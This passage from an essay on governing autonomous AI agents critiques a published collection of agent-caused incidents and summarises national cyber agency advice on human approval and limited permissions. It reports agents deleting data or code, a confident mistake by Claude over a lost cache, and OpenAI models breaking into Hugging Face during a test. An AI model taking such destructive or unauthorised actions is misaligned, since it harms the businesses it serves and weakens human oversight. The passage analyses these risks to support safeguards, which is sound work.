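Making the agent wait does not remove this kind of risk, since a breach can also end a business and reviewers miss some bad fixes. It is better to make the fatal outcome impossible by denying the agent permission to delete data and keeping a backup that its credentials cannot reach. The averages are a reasonable guide to the remaining decisions. The agent also needs a limit on repair attempts because, in Hochstein's scenario, *D* can grow with each failure. An agent that must stop and call someone after one failed repair can do less damage than one that keeps trying.

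### Why 188 incidents do not give a failure rate

To use the model, a company needs a realistic value for *p*. The largest published collection of incidents, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), cannot provide one. It draws on 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including the AI Incident Database, the OECD's records, the security press and online forums. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude to clean and sort the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

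Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, a data security company with an interest in making the problem look serious. Two months later, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026) used similar stories to promote the launch of the company's product for controlling agents.

The collection also has some errors and weak evidence. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which total 218, not 188 or 344. Some incidents may be counted twice, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. They write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although the company and its cloud provider had said a month earlier that all of it had been restored. Some cases rest on a single user's complaint on GitHub. One data exposure came from a publicly accessible database behind a customer-service chatbot, an ordinary misconfiguration rather than something an agent did.

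Even a perfect list of failures would not give a failure rate, which also depends on how many times agents did similar work. The collection includes 65 cases in which an agent deleted data or code. That would be one deletion in about 15,000 tasks if agents had carried out a million comparable tasks, or one in about 15 million if they had carried out a billion. Nobody has published the real number of tasks. Halamish and Tokarev expect that companies keep many incidents quiet, so the number of failures is uncertain too.

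The same gap makes the trend hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they connect with the spread of coding agents. If use grew faster than incidents, agents became safer per task during that period. Engineers also delete databases, so comparing agents with them would require a count of engineers' tasks as well.

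The collection is still useful as a list of what can go wrong. Deletion is the largest category of real-world damage, which supports withholding permission to delete first. To estimate *p*, a company would do better to count its own automatic fixes and how many of them it had to reverse or repair. Google could probably publish such a rate, since it stores a record of every AI Operator run and compares the agent's actions with what experts would have done.

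### What national cyber agencies recommend

In May 2026, CISA and its partners issued joint government guidance, published in Australia as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that are not sensitive, and to require a person's approval before high-impact actions such as resetting systems or deleting critical records.

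The agencies also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They recommend sorting actions by their likely impact, the chance of something going wrong, and how easily someone can reverse them. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and ask a person. That rule is sensible, but it would not have caught Claude's mistake about the lost cache, because Claude wasn't uncertain.

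Later statements give similar advice. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. It still advised that humans approve high-impact actions and that agents get more autonomy only as confidence grows. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended that people review, approve and monitor what agents do.

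The agencies tell organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. That is good advice when acting faster would only save staff time. It is less helpful for the public bucket, where waiting is a security risk, and the agencies give no method for weighing that risk against the risk of a bad fix. Their guidance covers AI agents, but they also suggest considering simpler solutions for repetitive tasks. Closing a public bucket is such a task, and a fixed rule that engineers have tested can do it in seconds without an agent, using a list of exceptions for buckets that are public on purpose.
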